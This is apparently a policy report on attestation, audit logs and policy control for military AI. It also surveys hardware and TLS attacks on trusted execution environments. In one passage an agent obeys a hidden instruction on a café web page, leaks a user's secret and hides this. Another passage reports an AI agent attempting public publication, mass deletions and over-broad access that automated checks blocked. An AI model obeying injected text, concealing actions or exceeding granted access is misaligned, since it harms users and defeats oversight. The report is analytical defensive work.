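A drawback of exact matching is that an agent can't follow an unexpected lead it finds in the third report, because that search was not in the plan. Duddu and colleagues accept this for a test environment, where a blocked action gives the regulator useful information. An intelligence unit would probably want looser rules for searching and exact rules for anything that leaves the network.

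The monitor cannot see what a tool does internally, and in one test it stopped 74 per cent of the forbidden operating-system calls on its own. Adding restrictions in the operating system raised this to 100 per cent. The chip's signature covers the list of what those restrictions should allow, but it does not directly confirm that the software installed them for a given request. The researchers suggest measuring the installed restrictions as well, but have not built this yet.

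*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) also enforces permissions outside the agent, and returns the relevant part of the log with each result so that the user can check it immediately. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that an action can require the receipt from the previous one. For example, the messaging tool could block a summary that has no receipt from the filter that checks for informants' names.

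Proving that the model received its system instructions is harder when the instructions are secret. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to let anyone with an ordinary computer check that an answer came from the promised weights, hidden instructions and sampling rule, without revealing them. The proof can pass even if a small share of calculations and tokens break the rules, so it would not guarantee every word, and one word may matter a great deal in a short military answer.

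### Finding the entries that a log leaves out

Investigators will often need the evidence months later, when they must be able to tell whether the log is complete. Signatures and hash chains can reveal changes to existing entries, but not events that were never recorded.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm whose agent has a correctly signed log of three external emails, while the firm's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao also cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log revealed none, but a log kept outside the agent's software revealed all 28.

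Military networks have natural places to keep a second log. For example, every message to the allied liaison officer might have to cross a gateway that a different unit runs. An auditor could compare the gateway's log with the agent's and investigate any message that appears in only one of them.

The auditor also needs a precise claim to test. "A supervisor approves every message to allies" is too vague. Zhao would have the force specify the policy and its version, the messages and dates covered, the records needed to check the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. One proven exception then contradicts the claim, and the auditor can call it supported only if every message matches. If a necessary record is missing, the auditor should return "undecidable" and name that record.

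The order of steps also matters, because a server that acts before it writes the log entry may crash in between and leave the action unrecorded. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) designed a system in which, before any of a user's data leaves the TEE, the software sends the exact contents, the recipient and the reason to a ledger in a separate TEE and waits for confirmation. This added only 0.44 per cent to the time an agent took on a set of everyday tasks. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) measures the overhead of ensuring that the signed record of a policy decision can survive a crash.

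In a demonstration by Shiina and colleagues, a user told an agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret elsewhere and not to mention it. The agent sent the secret and told the user only the opening hours. The ledger did not prevent the leak, but it let the user see exactly what the agent had sent and to whom.

An operator might try to hide such an entry by restoring an older copy of the ledger, or by keeping two ledgers and showing inspectors the one without the entry. The ledger's code, which runs in a TEE, guards against restored copies. To prevent the operator from swapping ledgers, each ledger creates its own permanent signing key. The user checks which key the AI service is bound to before sending any data, and later accepts records only from the ledger with that key.

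These protections let the user detect cheating, and Shiina and colleagues assume that a commercial provider will avoid cheating for fear of losing customers. An armed force that controls the ledger and can classify its contents has less to fear from outsiders. Its own inspectors or a court could still use the ledger, but only if they can get access.

### Who may change the rules?

Rules change for good reasons, such as when testers find a way around a filter. A verifier can confirm that the current rules match an approved version, but someone must first have the authority to approve that version.

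OpenAI keeps control of its own safety stack under its Pentagon deal. Google, by contrast, has to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works*, which cites a report by The Information on the April 2026 contract. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* concludes that Google's terms appear to give the Pentagon more freedom.

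| Who can sign a policy change | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor alone | It can fix a weak filter within hours | It can tighten the filter during an operation, and the force's reference value goes out of date |
| Armed force alone | The vendor cannot interfere | The force can remove a safeguard without the vendor knowing |
| Both together | Neither can change the rules secretly | Either can block a change the other needs |

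The dispute over OpenAI's contract shows the need for a clear record of which version is in force. A government lawyer confirmed that the document asking for minimal refusals was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Similar confusion could arise over which version of a software filter was in use. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a receipt for each action that identifies the policy version behind the decision and is signed by both the agent and the service that enforces the policy.

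#### How two-party approval would work

The vendor and the force could keep the filter settings, tool permissions and user roles in one policy file. Each new version would include a version number and the hash of the previous one. Both sides would review the file and sign it with their own keys.

A small loading program inside the TEE would hold both public keys and the last accepted version number. The start-up measurement would cover the program and the keys, so nobody could replace them unnoticed. The program would accept a new file only if both signatures were valid and the version number was higher than the last. The version check would prevent an insider from reinstalling an old, weaker policy that both sides had once signed. The program would then record the change in the ledger before applying it.

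If the two sides disagreed, the existing policy would stay in force, so a vendor could not stop the model by withholding its signature as long as policies did not expire. The vendor could still refuse to loosen a filter, which is the kind of veto that Hegseth rejected. Two-party approval therefore settles the technical question only after the parties have reached a political agreement on whether the vendor may have that veto.

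Government computer systems already use a version of this idea. NIST, the US standards institute, includes "dual authorization" in its catalogue of security controls. The control, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, requires two authorised people to approve certain commands and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also directs organisations to consider the risks of requiring two approvals when they need an immediate response.

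#### Emergency overrides

A filter that wrongly blocks a message warning of an attack could lead to deaths. Another control in the catalogue, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(10) Audited Override Of Access Control Mechanisms*, allows an override when there is a threat to human life or to a critical mission. The organisation decides in advance who may use the override and under what conditions, and the system keeps an audit record.

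For an AI model, the vendor and the force could sign, ahead of time, an emergency policy that relaxes some filters and keeps others on. In a crisis, an authorised officer would sign a short order stating the reason and an end time. The loading program would write the order to the ledger, switch to the emergency policy, and switch back at the end time. Because both sides had approved the emergency policy, its hash would be on the verifier's list. The vendor might see only how often officers used the override and for how long, while the reasons stayed classified.

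If the ledger were unreachable, a strict program would refuse the override when the officer needed it most. A second ledger at the same site would reduce that risk. The program could also store the order in its own protected memory and send it to the ledger later, but the order could be lost if the server failed first.

People may also come to treat an override as routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on a programming tool that asks for permission before it runs commands. Users started 25 per cent of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. Officers work under different conditions from programmers, but a force should expect some of the same pressure to skip checks. The signed records would let a commander notice if a unit was invoking the emergency policy every day.

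### What an approval click proves

If the supervisor approves the message about the bridge by clicking a button in the agent's own window, the only evidence of the approval would come from the agent's software. Zhao recommends an approval from a separate server that names the recipient and contains the hash of the attached file. If the agent changed the file afterwards, the gateway could detect that the hash no longer matched and refuse to deliver the message.

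The evidence would then show that someone using the supervisor's account approved this file for this recipient, but not that the supervisor had read it. Anthropic found that users of its programming tool approve 97 per cent of permission requests. To study how carefully people check these requests, the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

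An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic sells that check as part of its product and was arguing for it. The testers also had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. But the decline over a session probably matters to anyone who approves long lists of actions or targets.

Soldiers may be more careful than civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a hypothetical target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets were less likely than 702 members of the public in nine countries to trust the algorithm too much or too little. But the survey took about 12 minutes and could not reproduce the fatigue of a long shift. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people make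 more errors of this kind when a system is consistently accurate, so people may review a very good targeting aid least carefully.

Rejecting correct advice can be just as dangerous. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had dismissed their combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. A signed record of the order to fire would have been valid even though the order was a mistake.

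A force can still make approvals more meaningful. Users in Anthropic's data rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A supervisor may therefore think more carefully about one whole plan with clear limits than about fifty separate requests, and software can still check each action against the plan. A force could also occasionally plant false requests, as Anthropic did, and record how many its reviewers catch.

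### Why "lawful use" has no hash

Most of the Pentagon's AI agreements allow any lawful use. A computer can hash the text of a law, but whether a particular use is lawful also depends on facts about the world.

Duddu and colleagues describe a hospital's agent that sends a patient's test results to an insurer for payment. If the agent sends the same results to a marketing company, a different legal provision applies and the outcome may change. In their tests, the lawful and unlawful versions differed only in whether the recipient was permitted and the patient had consented, and the AI judge could read both facts. But the lawfulness of an air strike might depend on how many civilians are in a building, and the prompt may not include that number because nobody may know it.

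Contract wording can be just as hard to turn into a check. Under Google's agreement, its AI should not be used for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". According to The Decoder, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told The Information that this wording does not necessarily put a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. An engineer could write a rule requiring approval at that point, and attestation could show that the rule ran, but the engineer could not tell from the contract whether the rule was required.

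Lawyers and engineers can turn parts of the law into exact rules, for example that only analysts with a certain authorisation may search a database of citizens' phone records, and that each search must include a case number. A monitor can enforce these rules and sign a record of every search. A lawyer or inspector still has to read the case file to decide whether a search was justified.

### When an approved model does something unexpected

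A model can pass every check and still do something nobody foresaw. Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 groups of software containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, somebody asked it to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full control of the account. An automated check stopped all three actions.

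Checking the model's hash would not have given warning of any of them, because nobody had tampered with the model. Narrow permissions help more. Duddu and colleagues point to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. They argue that their system could have blocked network access in the operating system's kernel and recorded each attempt.

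Permissions cannot prevent harm caused by the content of a permitted action. The agent in the bridge example might omit from its summary the one report that contradicts the others. It would still have used the right tools in the right order, and the filter would have found no informants' names. The supervisor would have approved the exact file that reached the liaison officer, and every signature would be valid.

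## How can attestation be defeated or misled?

An attacker can fool a verifier by passing off another machine's genuine evidence or by forging evidence with a stolen key. The difficulty depends on whether the attacker controls the network, the host's software, the machine itself or the chip maker's signing keys. In 2025 and 2026 researchers demonstrated network, software and physical attacks on commercial products. Anyone who holds a chip maker's signing keys can forge evidence without such an attack, because verifiers accept whatever those keys sign.

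### Attacks on the connection

Suppose a key broker on a classified network is about to send a server the key that decrypts a model's weights. They communicate over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on secret keys and the server presents a certificate with its name. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence, so the broker can also check what software the server is running.

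Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden in Germany and his co-authors found two kinds of flaw in attested TLS and described them in separate papers. Press coverage such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* conflated the two kinds of flaw.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes an attack called diversion. The paper analyses an Intel protocol and a draft internet standard that both send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. This evidence identifies the server's software but not its owner, so an attacker who can redirect traffic could connect the broker to a different machine running the same approved software. That machine's TEE should still protect the key, so the harm may be small unless the attacker can also access its hardware.

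*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) describes relay attacks, which are more serious. The attacker forwards the broker's challenge to a genuine server and returns that server's genuine evidence, but the broker encrypts its data to the attacker's machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attacker can keep passing requests to the real service. An officer would then get correct answers and notice nothing.

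#### Why seven methods failed

To prevent a relay, the server has to tie its evidence to one connection by including some value from the handshake in what the chip signs. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet tested seven choices, including the client's random number, the server's public key and several combinations. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The property they wanted was roughly this:

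If the client accepts evidence E on a connection with key x, and the server produced E on a connection with key y, then x = y.

None of the seven methods achieved this for the key that encrypts the data sent over the connection, such as prompts or a model's decryption key. Both computers calculate that key from nearly the whole handshake, but the server has to send its evidence before the handshake is complete.

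The attack is harder against some products than others. Meta's AI service for WhatsApp tied its evidence only to the client's random number, which an attacker can forward. Cocos AI and Edgeless Systems' Contrast also included the server's public key, so an attacker would need the matching private key. That key might leak through a software fault or be predictable. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw that made some AMD processors return poorly randomised numbers while reporting success.

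When an officer's computer looks for a hash of the server's public key in the evidence, a match is reassuring only if the private key has never left the attested machine.

#### Responses and fixes

The researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI on both AMD and Intel hardware and rates the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10. *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI's own account, acknowledges the finding. One draft standard was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026, and the vendor Privasys moved to a different method in September. According to the September analysis by Sardar and colleagues, Meta's service and Contrast were still vulnerable. Sardar noted in a talk, also called *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, that the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed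 Meta's system extensively without finding the problem.

Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because several recent hardware flaws have lower severity ratings. This comparison is unreliable because two of the most damaging hardware attacks have no rating, as the chip makers consider them outside the protection they promise.

Sardar and his co-authors propose attesting after the handshake, when both sides already have the data key, so the evidence can include a value derived from it. They were still analysing this method formally in April. TLSLatch, a system by Gu and colleagues, attests the temporary key that the server creates for each connection and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. It works without changes to applications, which would suit a force with a lot of old software.

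*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) recommends attesting the machine first, giving it a shared secret only if it passes, and building the connection from that secret. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells this arrangement. He is right that the research found no fault in the chips or their signatures, but his method still needs a secure way to deliver the secret to the attested machine and no other.

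On an isolated network, an attacker must first gain access, perhaps through a compromised switch or a dishonest administrator. A force can make diversion harder by continuing to check ordinary certificates alongside attestation evidence, so that a server has to prove both who it belongs to and what it runs.

### Attacks from the host's software

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, defeated SEV-SNP on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support it, without opening the machine.

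AMD had designed the chips so that a flaw in old firmware would not undermine newer versions. Each chip contains a secret number called the root seed. The chip hashes the seed repeatedly to get a different value for each firmware version, and uses that value to make its signing key:

value for version n − 1 = hash(value for version n)

The chain starts from the root seed at the highest possible version, 255, and each lower version's value is a hash of the one above it. An attacker who breaks version 5 cannot calculate the value for version 6, because that would require reversing the hash. However, an attacker who has the root seed can calculate the value for every version.

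Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from an AMD chip, which let them forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version. They first ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the seed, but not from writing to them, and write access was enough to recover it. Buhren and colleagues had needed a physical attack to get the same secret in 2021.

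AMD published a notice about the firmware-loading flaw in May 2026. It replied that no action was necessary on the fuses, because an attacker must first exploit a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This answer is weak because AMD introduced versioned keys to stop old flaws from compromising new firmware, and the faulty code is in read-only memory that no update can change.

Requiring a minimum firmware version does not help the verifier here, because the attacker can forge the version. A cautious force would treat Milan servers as unattested. It would also have to consider who controlled them earlier, because a supplier or previous tenant who took the seed could still use it elsewhere.

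AMD has blocked many other attacks from the host. Shen and Qin's survey of earlier work describes hosts that sent false interrupts to a protected virtual machine, interfered while its memory protections were being set up, or loaded unauthorised microcode (the low-level instructions inside a processor). AMD addressed several of these with updates that raise the version number, so a verifier can reject chips that haven't been patched.

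In 2025, Takekoshi and colleagues showed that a host could hide code in the configuration tables it passes to a virtual machine at start-up. The measurements do not cover these tables, so the hashes stay correct while the host's code runs in the kernel. A military buyer should therefore ask for a list of everything the virtual machine accepts from the host without measuring it.

### Attacks on the machine itself

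In 2025, three research projects attacked the encrypted traffic between processor and memory using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. The hardware for the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, costs $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. The third, TEE.fail, extended the approach to DDR5, the newest type of server memory.

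| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Georgia Tech, Purdue | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Method | Observes encrypted traffic | Redirects memory requests | Observes encrypted traffic |
| TEEs affected | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cost of interposer | Up to $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |

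WireTap and TEE.fail work because current server processors use deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. An observer can recognise repeated values and gradually work out what they stand for. Intel moved to this weaker encryption to protect far more memory, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). Earlier processors for personal computers had stronger safeguards but could protect only 512 megabytes, while servers can protect a terabyte.

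Battering RAM uses an interposer to change which part of the memory a request reaches. In 2024 its designers published a related attack, BadRAM, which Intel and AMD blocked with checks at start-up. The new interposer passes those checks because it redirects requests only afterwards. KU Leuven quotes Jo Van Bulck, one of the researchers, as saying that limited physical access to the motherboard is enough to carry out the attack. The researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix it, according to Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek.

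#### What a stolen key allowed

TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from Intel servers that had passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. With these keys, they could sign false evidence on any computer, without using a TEE. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted a key from software inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a recent feature that hides encrypted memory from the host.

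They also obtained genuine evidence from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer and presented it as their own. In one demonstration, software for using a language model ran without protection and still passed both Intel and NVIDIA attestation. Deriving the nonces for the processor and the GPU from the same inputs, as the MITRE draft suggests, would not have prevented this, because an attacker with the Intel key can put any value into the processor's report and request evidence from the other computer's GPU with the matching nonce.

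Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. According to a description reproduced in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes but also requires control of the operating system. The server's owner has that control, though a spy with a few minutes in the server room might not.

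#### "Out of scope"

AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel also says that an optional integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode does not stop an attacker who only observes traffic, and Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

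The chip makers had published this limit years earlier, and it suits their usual customers. A company that rents servers from a large cloud provider relies on the provider's locks and guards, and wants the TEE to keep out hackers and curious administrators. Attestation evidence does not show how well a machine is physically protected, and Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to find out.

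### Who guards the server?

An armed force that checks its own servers in its own guarded building is fairly well protected, because an outsider would have to recruit someone with access or tamper with the hardware before delivery. Chips in the field are more exposed, since an enemy who captures one can spend as long as they like trying to break it.

Guarding a data centre does not prevent attacks that use keys stolen from hardware elsewhere. Someone could buy a genuine Intel server second-hand, extract its key and use it to impersonate a machine in a military data centre. The impersonation would succeed if the verifier accepted any up-to-date Intel processor. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only specific processors in known, secure places. A military force can do this easily by recording each chip's identity at delivery and rejecting all others.

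A customer who rents servers cannot easily make such a list. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a way to link a confidential virtual machine to a particular provider's data centre, using a separate security chip in the same machine. The customer must still trust the provider to certify its machines honestly. That may be reasonable for a defence ministry that has inspected the provider's buildings, but the method does not help a customer who suspects the provider.

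Guards are of little use when the site's owner is the party being checked. If an AI company releases its model only to attested servers in a military data centre, the military's technicians can still open those servers, and a defence ministry can easily afford the $1,000 an attack costs. The technicians could copy the weights from memory, or switch off the company's filters and forge evidence that they were still running. The guards would make this harder to discover because they would also keep out the company's inspectors.

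The company would then depend mainly on its contract and on the force's wish to keep receiving new models. An honest force could still offer better proof by letting cleared employees of the company inspect and seal the servers, then return without warning to check the seals. These inspections would make attestation more convincing by giving the company some evidence that nobody had opened the machines. If the force refused the inspections, the company would have good reason to discount the signed reports.

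If a cloud contractor owns the building, a military force relies on the contractor's staff for physical security, even if the force runs the verifier itself. The force can reduce this risk by posting its own guards or choosing a site where it controls the server room.

### The chip makers' keys

*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) explains that attestation evidence from Intel and AMD processors can be traced to a certificate authority run by the chip maker. Anyone who controlled that authority's signing key could certify a chip that did not exist. A computer with no TEE could then produce evidence with a valid chain of signatures.

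A thief or a corrupt employee might misuse the key, but a government would have more ways to apply pressure. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, and the US government might order one of them to certify a false chip, withhold security data from a foreign customer, or keep quiet about a flaw that an intelligence agency was using. None of the attacks described above depended on such an order, but Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic shows that the government does consider compelling technology companies.

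*Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty* (Sardar, 2026) lists dependence on chip makers outside Europe and the risk of supply-chain tampering as reasons to doubt claims of European sovereignty. Carina Hilt, a spokeswoman for Germany's federal cybersecurity office, said that confidential computing alone "cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty" and noted that users still depend on outside services such as identity and key management.

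How much this matters depends on who is checking. The US military has little reason to fear an order from its own government, so its main danger is theft of the keys. A European force using American chips has to trust both the companies and the US government. The Chinese and US militaries would presumably give very little weight to signatures from each other's countries.

Using chips from several makers adds only limited protection. A server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs has two roots of trust, but one government could compel both companies. TEE.fail also showed that someone who can forge the processor's evidence can pass off another GPU's evidence as the server's own.

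A force could instead add its own root of trust. At delivery, its technicians would install a separate security chip with a key that the force had created, and the verifier would require signatures from both chips. A false Intel certificate would then not be enough. This protects against impersonation by a distant machine, but not against a back door inside the processor. A country with the necessary industry could avoid that risk by designing its own processors, but other countries would then have to decide whether to trust its keys.

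### RAND's secure data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) addresses these threats by redesigning the whole building and its equipment, so that security does not depend on one chip. The design is for purpose-built sites that run trained models and protect them from the most advanced state attackers. It aims for Security Level 5, the highest level in RAND's earlier report on protecting model weights.

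The design divides the data centre into strictly isolated partitions, so that an intruder who takes over one cannot simply move to the next. Data diodes, which are hardware links that carry data in only one direction, connect the partitions. An attacker might reconfigure an ordinary firewall, which is software, but could not open a return path through a diode because the hardware has none. A relay attack needs messages to pass in both directions, so a one-way link in the right place would block it.

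A data centre used to answer questions must still let prompts in and answers out, so an attacker might try to smuggle the weights out in the answers, a little at a time. RAND therefore specifies the protocols for exchanges between partitions and calls for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has its stated properties. It also limits each component to the features it needs, from the overall concept down to the circuits. Smaller components are easier to verify and leave fewer places for flaws like the one in AMD's firmware loader.

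Formal verification checks only the properties that researchers specify. Sardar and his co-authors used the same tool for both of their papers on attested TLS. Their first analysis found diversion attacks and led to a corrected protocol, but it missed the relay attacks. They found those only when they tested a further property, in a model that already included the fix for diversion. RAND's engineers could also leave out an important property, although they would have a much simpler system to analyse.

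RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its data centre design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says builders could use proven technology today, but the next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the complete system has not yet been shown to work in operation.

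The armed forces may find fixed software the hardest of these limits to accept. Michael wants to be able to switch suppliers, and vendors sometimes need to repair a weak filter quickly. In a RAND-style centre, each change would need a slow review, or the proof would no longer apply. Limited connectivity would matter less for a model that reads a steady flow of reports than for an agent that has to search other networks and send messages. Replacing a failed GPU would also take longer because access is restricted. A force might reasonably build a few of these centres for its most sensitive models and run everyday work on ordinary attested servers.

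The design would protect a model from foreign intelligence services far better than current servers do. It gives less assurance to a vendor or ally who doubts the owner, because the owner hires the builders and holds the keys to the doors. An outside party could ask to inspect the diodes and wiring during construction, before the model arrived. It would need to inspect them again after every repair, since a technician replacing a failed part could also add an extra one.

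## Can attestation work on drones and other systems that lose contact?

RAND's design depends on a specially built and guarded site. A drone's computer flies over enemy territory, where jamming can cut it off from any verifier and the enemy can capture it after a crash. It must also be light and use little power. A data centre can take a server out of service if it fails a check, but a drone that fails one in the air must still fly to some destination.

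Spina and colleagues intend the MITRE draft for edge and tactical sites as well as the cloud. However, under the draft, a jammed drone would fail attestation once it had been silent for twice its reporting interval. A force could instead run the full check on the ground and authorize the drone to run its model for a limited time.

### Security chips in defence equipment

A trusted platform module (TPM) stores a computer's start-up measurements and signs them on request. It can also withhold a key until the measurements match expected values, which engineers call sealing. The US National Security Agency's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) describes how Windows protects encrypted disks this way. The disk unlocks only if the machine has the right TPM and started in the right state. Sealing is useful on a drone because it needs no radio link. If the computer restarts in flight,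 the TPM can release the model's key only to the approved software.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon's main cybersecurity instruction requires TPMs in drones. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 8500.01* (2014), buyers must get a TPM in new computers where the department's technical guides require one and the technology is available. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), from a Pentagon information centre, still listed the instruction in November 2025. The instruction's examples of computers include servers, laptops, tablets and phones. Weapons systems come under a separate heading, and officials tailor the security controls to each platform.

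The technical guides require TPMs for protecting users' credentials and, on many devices, stored data. NSA only recommends other uses, such as monitoring start-up measurements, because it believes some of these could make devices unavailable for missions. In 2024 it also knew of no finished product that could compare TPM evidence with reference values and decide in real time whether to admit a device to a network. Few vendors published the reference values, though a force that builds its drones' software can calculate many of them itself.

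Unlike a TPM, secure boot can block a bad program by checking signatures or hashes before code runs. However, secure boot gives a remote verifier no evidence. The NSA recommends combining the two.

### What an edge processor can protect

NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, a small computer for robots, has 128 gigabytes of memory and can perform up to 2,070 trillion low-precision operations a second, according to NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Review*. An 8-billion-parameter language model needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it would fit easily in that memory.

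NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes a root of trust much like a server's. Code built into the chip checks the next program against keys in write-once fuses. This chain of checks ends at the bootloader, where a second scheme takes over, and the drone's builder has to enable that scheme too. Thor also has a firmware TPM, which runs inside the processor's TEE, according to NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM*. This TPM would probably satisfy the Pentagon's instruction, since NSA accepts TPMs built into a TEE and rejects those with no link to security hardware.

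The TEE gives the model itself much less protection. NVIDIA's *OP-TEE* describes a protected area for trusted applications, which run beside the ordinary operating system. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can protect a whole model while it runs, but a brief, tentative reply on the company's developer forum, in the thread *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor*, indicates that Thor does not support this. If it is right, the drone can keep the decryption key in its TEE but must hold the decrypted weights in memory outside the TEE, where an intruder who took over the operating system could probably read them.

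Software updates can also make attestation fail. NVIDIA changed how the firmware TPM generates one type of identity key between two versions of Jetson's software, so owners who upgrade must keep the old TPM software, switch to another key type or issue new certificates. If a force missed this, its own drones could fail the check before launch.

### A six-hour permission

Suppose an armed drone uses an onboard model to recognise military vehicles. The mission should take four hours, and the force allows six.

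1. The launch station sends a nonce. The drone's TPM signs it together with measurements of the start-up software, the weights and the policy file.
2. The station compares the measurements with its reference values and its list of withdrawn versions. If they fail, the crew keeps the drone on the ground and launches another.
3. If they pass, the station signs a permission. It sends this with the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this drone's TEE can open it.
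4. A small program in the TEE releases the weights to the model's software and starts a countdown.
5. When the countdown ends, the program deletes the key and orders a separate flight controller to disconnect the model from the steering and the weapon.

The permission could take this form:

Sign(drone's identity ‖ hash of weights ‖ hash of policy ‖ permitted area ‖ six hours)

As on a server, deleting the key alone would not stop a model that is already running. The countdown should use the drone's own clock, since an enemy can fake satellite time signals. The drone must also save the remaining time where a restart cannot reset it, or anyone could extend the permission by switching the computer off and on.

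Spina and colleagues are stricter about restarts. Their draft requires a restarted machine to repeat the full check with the verifier, even if it passed before. A drone out of contact cannot do that, so a brief power fault would leave it without the model for the rest of the flight. Using a sealed key and a saved countdown is a reasonable compromise for a short mission, though the drone would not learn of a withdrawal while out of contact.

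The policy file should include the weapon's operating mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in the field. If engineers build that limit into software, the station can confirm before launch that the limit is on.

### When the permission runs out

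If the drone is still out of contact after six hours, it has to follow a rule that the force chose in advance.

| Rule at expiry | Cost in safety | Cost in military use |
|---|---|---|
| Stop: shut down the model and land at once | The drone may come down on people, or where the enemy can collect it | The force loses the mission and probably the drone. An enemy can cause this by jamming renewals |
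| Simpler mode: disconnect the model, lock the weapon and fly home on a basic autopilot | The autopilot may get lost or hit something if satellite navigation is jammed | The force loses the rest of the mission but may recover the drone |
| Carry on with the model | A withdrawn or faulty model can keep choosing targets | None at first, but a faulty model may waste the weapon or hit friendly troops |

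For most armed drones, the simpler mode is the best choice, and it fits Pentagon policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A drone out of contact cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement, although the directive would let it keep flying.

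The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lost communications from choosing and attacking targets that no authorised person had selected. A force could apply the same restriction as soon as a drone loses contact, and apply the full lock only at expiry. The policy may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year.

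Other systems need different rules. An unarmed drone mapping a flooded valley could reasonably carry on, since a withdrawn model might give its users a bad map but could not fire at anyone. If a system that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship stopped, the crew might die. Its operators are close by, so they can renew its permission by cable and keep a manual mode ready.

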